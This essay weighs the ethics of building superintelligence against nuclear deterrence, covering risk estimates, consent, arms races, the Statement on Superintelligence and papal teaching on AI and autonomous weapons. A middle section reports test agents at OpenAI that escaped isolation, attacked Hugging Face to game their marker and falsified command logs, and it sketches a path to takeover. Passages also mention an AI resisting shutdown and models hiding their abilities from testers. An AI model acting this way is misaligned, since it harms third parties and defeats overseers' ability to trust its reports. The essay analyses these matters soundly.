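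The argument from hostages can apply even if the holder has no settled plan to kill, but the holder must be using the danger to civilians to influence their government. Sagan's reply about low-yield warheads suggests a way to tell whether this is happening. If a state could disable an enemy's air defences without cutting off electricity to the nearby city, but cut it off anyway because the residents' suffering would put pressure on their leaders, it would be using the residents as hostages.

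Even then, the state could abandon the scheme and keep the AI. The objection would extend to possession only if the system had no real use outside the scheme, as might be true of one built solely to poison a city's water supply.

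## Whether the argument from risk applies to advanced AI

A company that builds a very powerful AI system may not plan to kill anyone or want to pressure any government. In that case, the arguments from intention and hostages don't apply, but the argument from risk still might. If the system could kill everyone, building it exposes people to a risk of death that they never agreed to, whatever the company hopes will happen.

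Even a small chance of human extinction would be a large risk to impose. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths, slightly more than the Second World War caused. Each person would have a one in a hundred chance of being killed, about the same as from 50 years of ordinary traffic at the American road death rate of the 1980s. If the 1 per cent figure were right, an AI company could not argue, as a defender of deterrence could, that the risk to each person was no worse than the risk on the roads.

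The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it starts to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers for permission, and they refuse. Häggström compares him with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. In Altman's case the probability of disaster was unknown, and the possible benefits and harm were both vastly greater. Unlike the driver, Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives might be at stake.

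That humanity has survived OpenAI's release of GPT-5 that month does not show that the release was a good idea, just as a taxi's safe landing on the far side would not show that the driver was right to jump.

### Estimates without a track record

Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, reports that many experts put the chance at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was 5 per cent, though the question also covered a permanent loss of human power short of extinction. According to Häggström, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2023 that the risk was between 10 and 25 per cent, and his company has continued to develop AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that extinction would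 follow if anyone built a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

The usual explanation of the risk is that an AI system could harm people without malice. According to Rendall and colleagues, developers train AI systems by rewarding the results they want, which leaves the developers unsure what goals a system has acquired. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might take resources that people need to live. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it could not achieve much once it was off. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

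People who forecast nuclear war know that the weapons work and can study past false alarms, but nobody has built a superintelligence. James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. Their example shows that a threat can be real before anyone can conceive of it, but it does not help anyone choose between risk estimates of 10 per cent and 0.01 per cent.

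Surveys of experts may not help much either. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger famous, for relying on surveys about when human-level AI would arrive. Respondents may have already absorbed the belief that technology is about to accelerate beyond human control, in which case the surveys partly measured how popular that belief was. The same could be true of surveys about extinction. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça accept that superintelligence is possible but call it a "charismatic" threat, adapting Max Weber's term for the hold that some leaders have over their followers. People can worry about only so many things, and a vivid danger may get more than its share of attention, though a charismatic threat can also be serious, as nuclear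 war is.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne approach the question by looking for "survival stories", accounts of how humanity might survive. In one, AI systems become extremely powerful but do no harm because we align them, which means giving them goals that fit human values. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes reasoning in which one first assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then looks for what might save us.

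Suppose four things might prevent advanced AI from causing destruction, such as a technical barrier, a ban, successful alignment and close supervision. If each has an even chance of failing once the others have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance of failing, it is about 41 per cent. Reasonable people could hold either view, so we should expect a wide range of estimates. The estimate also depends on the starting assumption, which here is that destruction will happen unless something prevents it. Someone who started by assuming that new technologies are usually survivable would instead ask how disaster could happen, and would probably reach a much lower figure.

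A person can act recklessly even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them looked into it and thought it very unlikely. The test went ahead even though the report on their work ended by calling further research "highly desirable". Häggström points out that the people in charge did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. He found a similar sentence in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. It said that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, but that the risks needed more research, and OpenAI still released the model.

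Some risks must be small enough for a builder to impose. Häggström would not object to a one in 10³⁰ chance of catastrophe, and thinks he runs a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses the street. A one in a million chance of killing everyone would still mean about 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that figure seriously but does not base his argument on it, because philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms.

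The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction we would accept in return for the benefits of AI. His own is 2 per cent, partly because AI might save us from other disasters. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The comparison with Faust is also imperfect, because he risked only his own soul and not other people's lives.

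Häggström believes the present risk is well above 10 percent, but his argument does not depend on that estimate. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, and that they currently cannot. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and a clever enough model might hide its abilities from the testers. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) adds that alignment researchers assume we should build AI with general intelligence, when we ought to ask first whether we should.

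Putting the burden of proof on the builder seems right for a danger this large. Passengers can refuse to be driven over a gap without working out the odds of a crash, but they do need some reason to think a crash is possible. Someone who finds the idea of a hostile superintelligence unbelievable will therefore not think that the burden has shifted. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that governments have an international obligation to regulate AI, accepts that AI systems improving themselves might soon hit diminishing returns. It claims only that we cannot prudently rule out an explosive increase in their abilities. That may be enough to justify demanding that companies produce evidence of safety.

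### Risky surgery on people who never signed the form

The main benefit claimed for nuclear weapons is that they prevent wars. A superintelligence might cure diseases, slow ageing and make everybody richer, so its builders can defend the risk by citing benefits that nuclear weapons don't offer.

Bostrom is now the best-known advocate of that defence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he writes that developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is old age and disease, which will kill everyone now alive if nothing changes. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for hurrying. In many of his models, the best plan is to reach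 human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

Such a calculation can favour a terrible gamble. Suppose that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a superintelligence would either kill them at once or let them live another 1,000 years. Even with a 90 per cent chance of being killed, their expected remaining life would rise from 40 years to 100. Few people would take that bet for themselves, let alone for their children. According to a reply in an online discussion of the paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, counting only existing people need not be the correct view all things considered, but may be part of a more plausible one.

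Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his biggest influences, wrote in *Full speed ahead* that he found this kind of argument for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 and worried that AI would kill him before he turned 65.

The most important choice is whether to build a superintelligence soon or later. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would stop all those deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to as many expected deaths as a 0.7 per cent chance of killing everyone. Waiting a year would therefore save lives if safety research in that time cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 9. If the whole risk is only 0.5 per cent, no amount of research could justify even a year's wait by this measure. Counting future generations as well would favour waiting, because extinction would prevent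 them from ever living and a delay would not.

The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A surgeon who operated on sleeping strangers would be committing a crime, even if they were all ill and the likely benefits outweighed the risks, and some of them would have refused. A man of 85 with cancer might gladly accept a one in ten chance of dying tomorrow for a good chance of a cure, but a healthy girl of five has far more to lose and far less need to hurry. The woman in Lagos who objected to nuclear risks might also ask whether the cures would reach her, since the companies developing the technology are mostly American and would set the prices.

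Even so, a rule that required the agreement of every person exposed to a risk would forbid driving. Häggström discusses this problem, drawing on the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If each person had a veto, one objector could block any large engineering project, and technological progress would halt. But without vetoes individuals could not opt out, so in Hansson's view it would be wrong to speak of informed consent.

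Häggström's solution is collective consent. He thinks a company needs the approval of a well-informed public, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue, and that the public has not given it. Most countries settle questions about dams and nuclear power stations through collective consent. But the woman in Lagos would still have no vote, since American voters cannot consent for Nigerians. For a danger that reaches everyone, collective consent would have to come from something like an agreement among governments, and many of those governments are not accountable to their own people.

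### Harm from a system that nobody has released

A state can keep a warhead for decades without using it. An AI model also does nothing until somebody runs it, but people pay for models to use them, and developers can't find out how dangerous a model is without running it. The closest thing to mere possession in AI is therefore a model that a company runs on its own computers and has not released. Bostrom's advice to hurry to human-level AI and pause before deployment depends on this stage being reasonably safe. Häggström doubts that it is, because a model that was dangerously good at manipulating people could manipulate the staff testing it.

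The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, gives some support to that doubt. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts of what the agents had done.

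OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents an impossible task, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They already knew how to produce the right answers. But they believed an automatic marker would check how they had found the answers, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the rest. Their written reasoning shows that they joined in despite recognising that the attack was out of bounds and unethical.

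Nobody outside the company had to misuse the system for this to happen. This matters for the argument from risk because a rule about releasing dangerous models would come too late to prevent some of the harm. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated also contained small-scale falsification, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The agents were trying to fool the marker rather than the staff, but a company relies on the same records to show that its models are safe.

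The attack was still a very long way from mass death. The agents were trying to score well on a test, and the attack faded by 12 July partly because many of their runs had ended. But in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the cheating AI systems were doing six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company. These agents might then recruit newer models, gain control of the company's research, and eventually seize power from governments that had come to depend on its systems.

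Her prediction for those six months covers only the hidden copy. Each later step requires people to keep handing over work without noticing, and a reader who replied to her listed several ways a takeover might happen and doubted that most of them would be available so soon. "More than 50%" is also an impression, since nobody knows how long the path to a takeover is. Like the false alarms of the Cold War, the incident shows that safeguards fail, and can fail on a large scale, but it shows very little about how often such a failure would kill anyone.

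### The defence that someone else will build it

AI developers who admit the danger often say that stopping would achieve nothing, because a less careful company or a hostile government would build the system instead. Nuclear powers make a similar argument against disarming alone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning of people who want their country to race. The numbers show only the order in which each side ranks the outcomes.

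| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 for each | 0 for you, 4 for the rival |
| You race | 4 for you, 0 for the rival | 2 for each |

Each side scores more by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the table is wrong because it underrates the dangers to the winner, who would also suffer if the system escaped control. If winning alone is worth only 2 and racing together only 1, each side does best to hold back when its rival holds back and to race when its rival races. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. But they deny that any opponent is certain to, and point out that racing yourself makes your opponent more likely to race.

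Rendall and colleagues find little evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, which would profit from a race. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China under certain conditions.

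Nuclear powers can answer the argument from risk better than AI developers can. If deterrence works, American missiles make Russian missiles less likely to be fired. A second superintelligence project does nothing to stop the first from going wrong, and may make that more likely by giving the first project's builders a reason to hurry. If the second project is reckless, it also adds a risk of its own.

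In a better version of the defence, the careful builder uses its lead to make the technology safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes Washington would want to use its lead for safety and that China would not attack first. The industry's history is not encouraging. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders partly distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Each new company could say that it would be more careful than the last, but together they increased the number of competitors from one to four.

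When many companies compete, the least cautious one decides what happens to everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If five companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a deadly system to be safe, the chance that at least one builds it is about 41 per cent.

Häggström says that explaining why people behave in a certain way does not automatically excuse it. A hired killer cannot excuse himself by saying that another man would have taken the contract. Under the argument from risk, however, it matters how much difference the builder makes. If a rival would finish an equally dangerous system in the same month, a company that stopped would save hardly anyone. It could still lobby for rules that would stop its rivals too. A company that lobbies against such rules while arguing that a rival would build the system anyway is helping to make that claim true.

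### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for that kind of rule. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* demands a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Obama aide Susan Rice and former Trump aide Steve Bannon. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Duke and Duchess of Sussex had also signed. The number of signatures later passed 71,000.

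The two conditions match the two complaints in the argument from risk, that the danger is too great and that nobody has agreed to it. In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complained that companies were proceeding without "broad public consent". The Statement covers only development, whereas the treaty banning nuclear weapons also forbids possession and use. This limit makes sense if Rendall and colleagues are right that people could stop a hostile superintelligence only before it existed. A system that had copied itself across the internet might be impossible to recall, even though South Africa was able to dismantle its bombs.

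The Statement also does not treat superintelligence as wrong in itself, because the prohibition would end once its conditions were met. The Statement's most prominent critic, Dean Ball, objected to the ban being conditional. Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and later debated the Statement with the physicist Max Tegmark in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball debate*. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said that we should never build superintelligence. He could not see how research would continue under a ban that lasted until somebody had proved superintelligence safe, and he thought enforcing the ban would take a global body with dangerous powers. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) likewise called the ban "misguided and potentially dangerous".

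The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had signed the statement, replied in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that there were other choices besides unchecked development and an unchecked world authority. He agreed that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and wanted the risk brought down to an acceptable level, as with most other things. Tegmark pointed out that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour was much easier to ban. He is surely right about that, and right that a slogan is not a policy, but these are objections to enforcement, and a company could accept all of them and still have no right to take the risk.

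One reader of Zvi's blog asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had broad scientific consensus and strong public support before people developed it. Probably none did, but very few gave experts reason to fear that everyone would die. The institute's own polling, which Zvi quotes, found that 64 per cent agreed with the Statement's position and 5 per cent supported carrying on as now. Even if that is accurate, people who say they want a ban may not have considered what they would give up for it.

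*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is more open about the drawbacks of its proposed treaty. It concedes that the treaty would forgo useful AI, cost industry and investors money, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and open some paths to authoritarian rule, but judges all this better than a race. As algorithms improved, the inspectors would also have to watch more and more ordinary computers. People who died of a disease that a superintelligence could have cured would have a complaint against the ban as well, and nobody would have consulted them either. But their complaint, that others had failed to rescue them by a method that might have killed everyone, would be weaker than that of people whom somebody had put in danger.

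## What recent popes mean by disarming AI

When Pope Leo XIV says that artificial intelligence as a whole must be "disarmed", he means that companies and governments should change how they build and use it, not that they should get rid of it. The ban he has pressed for by name covers only weapons that select whom to kill without human control. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, wants governments to ban superintelligence for the time being.

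Leo used the word "disarmed" on 25 May 2026, when he presented his encyclical in person at the Vatican. In the speech, published as *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he admitted that it was a strong word and said he had chosen it to attract attention. He recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament, then said that AI must be disarmed "in a similar sense", freed from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

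In his next sentence, Leo compared AI with nuclear energy, which "must be at the service of all and of the common good", rather than with the bomb. A country can scrap its warheads and keep its power stations. In this comparison, AI as a whole corresponds to nuclear technology, and only some things people make with it correspond to warheads. Francesca Rossi of IBM had drawn the same distinction in 2024.

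Leo also gave a broader reason for nuclear disarmament than fear and the risk of an accident, which Pope Francis had cited when he condemned possession. Leo said that every great technical power affects people's lives and so needs "adequate moral discernment and public control". That is a good reason to regulate AI, but it would not by itself show that possessing nuclear weapons is wrong, since a government could have warheads under very strict public control.

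Leo XIV also speaks more warmly about AI engineers than he probably would about people who design warheads. He said he had listened to engineers working "with sincere enthusiasm" on technologies that could relieve immense suffering, and he told his audience not to fear AI.

### Never neutral, and sometimes wrong by design

In paragraph 9 of the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) calls technology "not inherently evil" in the abstract but never neutral in practice. For example, a method of ranking people is only mathematics in the abstract, but to use it, someone must decide what to rank people by and what happens to those at the bottom. In his May speech, Leo mentioned algorithms that use prejudiced data to deny people healthcare or jobs. According to Aleteia's *The future of science according to Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he told the Pontifical Academy of Sciences on 24 September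 that every technology reflects "a particular understanding of the human person".

Calling AI "not inherently evil" does not rule out condemning it. Vatican diplomats made much the same concession about possessing nuclear weapons in 2014 and still called it immoral. The difference is that Leo thinks much existing AI is useful.

Paragraph 104 goes further and says that some systems are wrong by design. This is the closest the encyclical comes to calling any AI wrong in itself. Suppose a government buys a system built to score citizens' loyalty and cut the disloyal off from jobs and hospitals. If the design itself is wrong, the government has done something wrong before it punishes anyone, just as a nuclear power may be doing wrong before it fires anything. But developers can often remove the objectionable part of an AI system and keep the rest, whereas a warhead that cannot explode is useless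 as a weapon.

In paragraph 110, Leo says that disarming AI "does not mean rejecting technology". He has used the word loosely before. Days after his election in May 2025, he asked journalists to disarm their words, which did not mean that they should stop writing. In his first message for the World Day of Peace, *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV for the 59th World Day* (2025), he appealed for an "unarmed and disarming" peace. When he asks people to disarm AI, he is partly asking for a change of attitude.

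This makes the word easy to criticise. It is too strong for most AI. A translation program, for example, cannot be disarmed because it is, as Horowitz and Kahn say of AI, "not a weapon at all". The word is also too vague for a company to act on, so Dean Ball's complaint about the Statement on Superintelligence, that a slogan is not a policy, would be just as fair here. If a firm sells the same model to a hospital and an air force, disarming it could mean refusing the air force, requiring an officer to approve every strike, or merely having better motives.

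Leo's rules are clearer when he stops talking about AI in general.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI in general | Lethal autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What popes condemn | Using them, threatening to use them and possessing them | Using AI to dominate or exclude people, and systems that are wrong by design | Leaving the decision to kill to a machine |
| Who has to act | The nuclear-armed states above all | Developers, companies, governments and users | All states, preferably through a treaty |
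| Main reasons given | Fear, accidents, mass death, wasted money | Human dignity, fairness, concentration of power | Moral judgement and responsibility belong to people |
| What remains permissible | Peaceful nuclear energy | Most AI | Weapons under effective human control |

The teaching on AI is milder than the teaching on possessing nuclear weapons, but it was issued in a more authoritative form: Leo wrote about AI in an encyclical, while Francis condemned possession in speeches. A commentary, *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, makes a similar comparison between the encyclical and *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025. The commentary says the note laid the ethical groundwork and the encyclical gave the subject the full weight of Catholic social teaching.

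### Who may decide to kill

Leo sets limits on AI in war in paragraphs 197 to 200. He says that nobody may entrust a lethal or irreversible decision to a machine. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision to use lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". The USCCB, the American bishops' conference, says that paragraph 200 also requires a clear chain of responsibility leading to a human being, and a shared international framework to slow the arms race and protect civilians.

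These limits still allow armed forces to use AI. A program may search satellite pictures for tanks and show any it finds to an officer, who decides whether to attack. But the officer's control has to be effective. If she must approve sixty targets an hour, she has a minute for each, which is hardly enough to find out whether a family lives next door.

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets that match a description in its software, without asking for that person's approval. That person may not know whom it will hit, or when or where. Remotely piloted drones are not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI at all.

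*Antiqua et Nova* had called such weapons a grave ethical concern because machines lack the human capacity for moral judgement. In June 2025, according to the USCCB, Leo quoted another part of the note to argue that having a great deal of data is different from being intelligent. In October 2026 he applied this to war, saying that a person put on a target list may become a mere set of data (TVN24's *Papież apeluje o "rozbrojenie" sztucznej inteligencji. "Istnieje niebezpieczeństwo*).

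Pope Leo XIV also worries that people will use machines to escape blame. In his message for January 2026, he accused political and military leaders of shirking responsibility by delegating life-and-death decisions to machines, and called this a destructive betrayal of the humanism that protects every civilisation (News Ghana, *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against Delegating Military Decisions to Artificial Intelligence*). For the same reason, he opposes giving AI systems legal personhood, which he thinks would leave victims facing "a faceless entity" (Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

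If Walzer was right that the people who arrange an automatic missile launch are responsible for it, then an officer who sends out an autonomous drone is still responsible for what it does. But Leo can reply that she is then responsible for killing people she never considered. Noncombatant immunity requires her to ask whether a particular target is a soldier or a farmer, and she has left that question to the software.

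A harder objection is that an autonomous weapon might mistake civilians for soldiers less often than tired and frightened troops do, perhaps half as often. Better engineering could solve the problem if the trouble with autonomous weapons is that they are unpredictable, but not if handing over the decision to kill is itself wrong. Francis seems to have held the stricter view, since he told G7 leaders in 2024 that nobody should ever let a machine decide to take a human life. Anyone who judges weapons by the number of innocent people they kill will find that view difficult to accept.

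The rule about human control is separate from the case against nuclear weapons, which is mainly about who dies or lives in danger. The popes would condemn an American president's order to destroy Moscow, even though a human would be in full control. Leo would ban a drone that chose its own targets, even if it attacked only tank crews in open desert and might never endanger a civilian, because the argument about autonomous weapons is also about whether a human makes the decision to attack.

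The two concerns overlap if a machine can launch nuclear weapons. But a promise to keep a person in charge of every launch, like the one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in 2024, satisfies only the rule about autonomous weapons. The missiles would still exist, and the other objections to them would still apply.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

On 30 October 2026 Leo asked governments to use a conference in Geneva the following month to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". The conference was due to review the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross had made similar appeals, and in August they jointly warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines".

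Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and any one of them could have blocked the proposal because the convention's 128 members decide by consensus. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, adds that some formal sessions had been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

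The delegates reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. A group of government experts has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

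Leo had asked for steps towards a ban, and a mandate to draft a text is one. But armed forces may keep buying the weapons while the experts work, and the opponents can still block a binding text in two years.

The campaign against nuclear weapons avoided that problem with a treaty that did not need the nuclear powers' consent, though those powers did not join it. InfoCom reports that some observers now want states to consider a separate process for autonomous weapons too. That process would probably produce a stronger text, but fewer of the main manufacturers would sign it.

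It is also unclear exactly what a ban would cover. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. That rule would probably let a warship keep a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. Leo's general appeal does not mention such a gun, but the reasons he gives hardly apply to it, because its targets are not human.

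### Risk without a ban

Leo gave his October speech to AI researchers at a meeting that the Future of Life Institute had organised with the Pontifical Academy for Life. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, one of the researchers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that the leading companies were trying to build superhuman machines while admitting that success might well kill everyone on Earth. He wanted the companies to develop systems that would stay under human control instead.

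Leo told the researchers that a reliable system serving people was worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose effects nobody could properly foresee or control. He also criticised treating AI "only as a race to be won", as Europa Press reported in *El Papa León XIV pide a los Estados "pasos concretos"*, because people who think only of the finishing line forget those left behind. Anyone who took this advice would have a good reason not to build a superintelligence with present methods. But Leo was comparing kinds of system, and reports of the speech mention a ban on autonomous weapons but none on superintelligence.

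This is surprising, because Francis had condemned possessing nuclear weapons partly because an accident with them could destroy humanity. If Russell is right, an AI company could also destroy humanity by mistake, and Francis's reasoning would seem to rule out its project.

One explanation is that Leo doesn't think a pope should settle how dangerous AI is. In a passage 24 Chasa quotes, the encyclical says the Church claims no final word on many concrete questions and wants experts to debate them honestly. Experts disagree far more about superintelligence than about what a warhead does to a city. That disagreement justifies caution about the probabilities, but it is a weaker reason to wait until everybody agrees, since a superintelligence that escaped control might be impossible to recall.

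*Antiqua et Nova* had already said that some researchers' fear that AI might threaten humanity's survival deserved serious attention. It cited the Second Vatican Council, which had called for "an entirely new attitude" to war while discussing weapons of mass destruction. The note did not say that building such an AI system would be wrong.

Leo's practical answer is closer to John XXIII's in 1963 than to Francis's in 2017. John XXIII wanted countries to disarm together under inspection. Leo said in October that the "most urgent" task was to create international institutions that could apply ethical principles to AI (Mint's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*). He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for people harmed by AI. Infobae's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas* (2026) reports that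 he also complained that governments and companies were not doing enough. But he did not say that developers must stop work until the institutions exist.

### Nobel laureates and other religious leaders

On 2 December Leo received Nobel peace laureates who had come to Rome for a summit on nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. He asked them to keep working "so that artificial intelligence may become an instrument of peace", according to Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes 'an instrument'* (2026). Leo hopes AI can serve peace, but he rejects the view, held by supporters of deterrence, that nuclear weapons already do.

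At a press conference the day before, the peace campaigner Joseph Gerson had named AI alongside nuclear weapons and climate change as an "immediate" threat to human existence. He mentioned estimates of up to a 20 per cent chance that AI would destroy humanity. But his main worry was that armed forces using AI would make a mistake that started a nuclear war, a worry that doesn't depend on superintelligence being possible.

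Cardinals Fabio Baggio and Silvano Tomasi had addressed the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War in July. Catholic Culture's *Cardinals address Nobel laureates, scholars at Castel Gandolfo gathering* (2026) reports that the assembly's members were drafting a peace declaration covering AI, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. More than 30 laureates came to Rome to close the meeting, and participants signed the declaration at the city hall (Taboada and Torres Fonseca, 2026, *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*). Some laureates called the encyclical "a giant step forward" in preventing nuclear war driven by AI (OSV News' *Nobel Prize laureate*). That seems generous, since no nuclear-armed state has changed its plans because of the encyclical.

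Leaders of other religions have also compared AI to nuclear weapons, mainly through their choice of meeting place. In July 2024, Buddhist, Shinto, Hindu and other representatives went to Hiroshima to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life had launched four years earlier. The Call asks developers to make their systems transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. It does not ask anyone to give up a system, so a company could sign it and keep trying to build a superintelligence.
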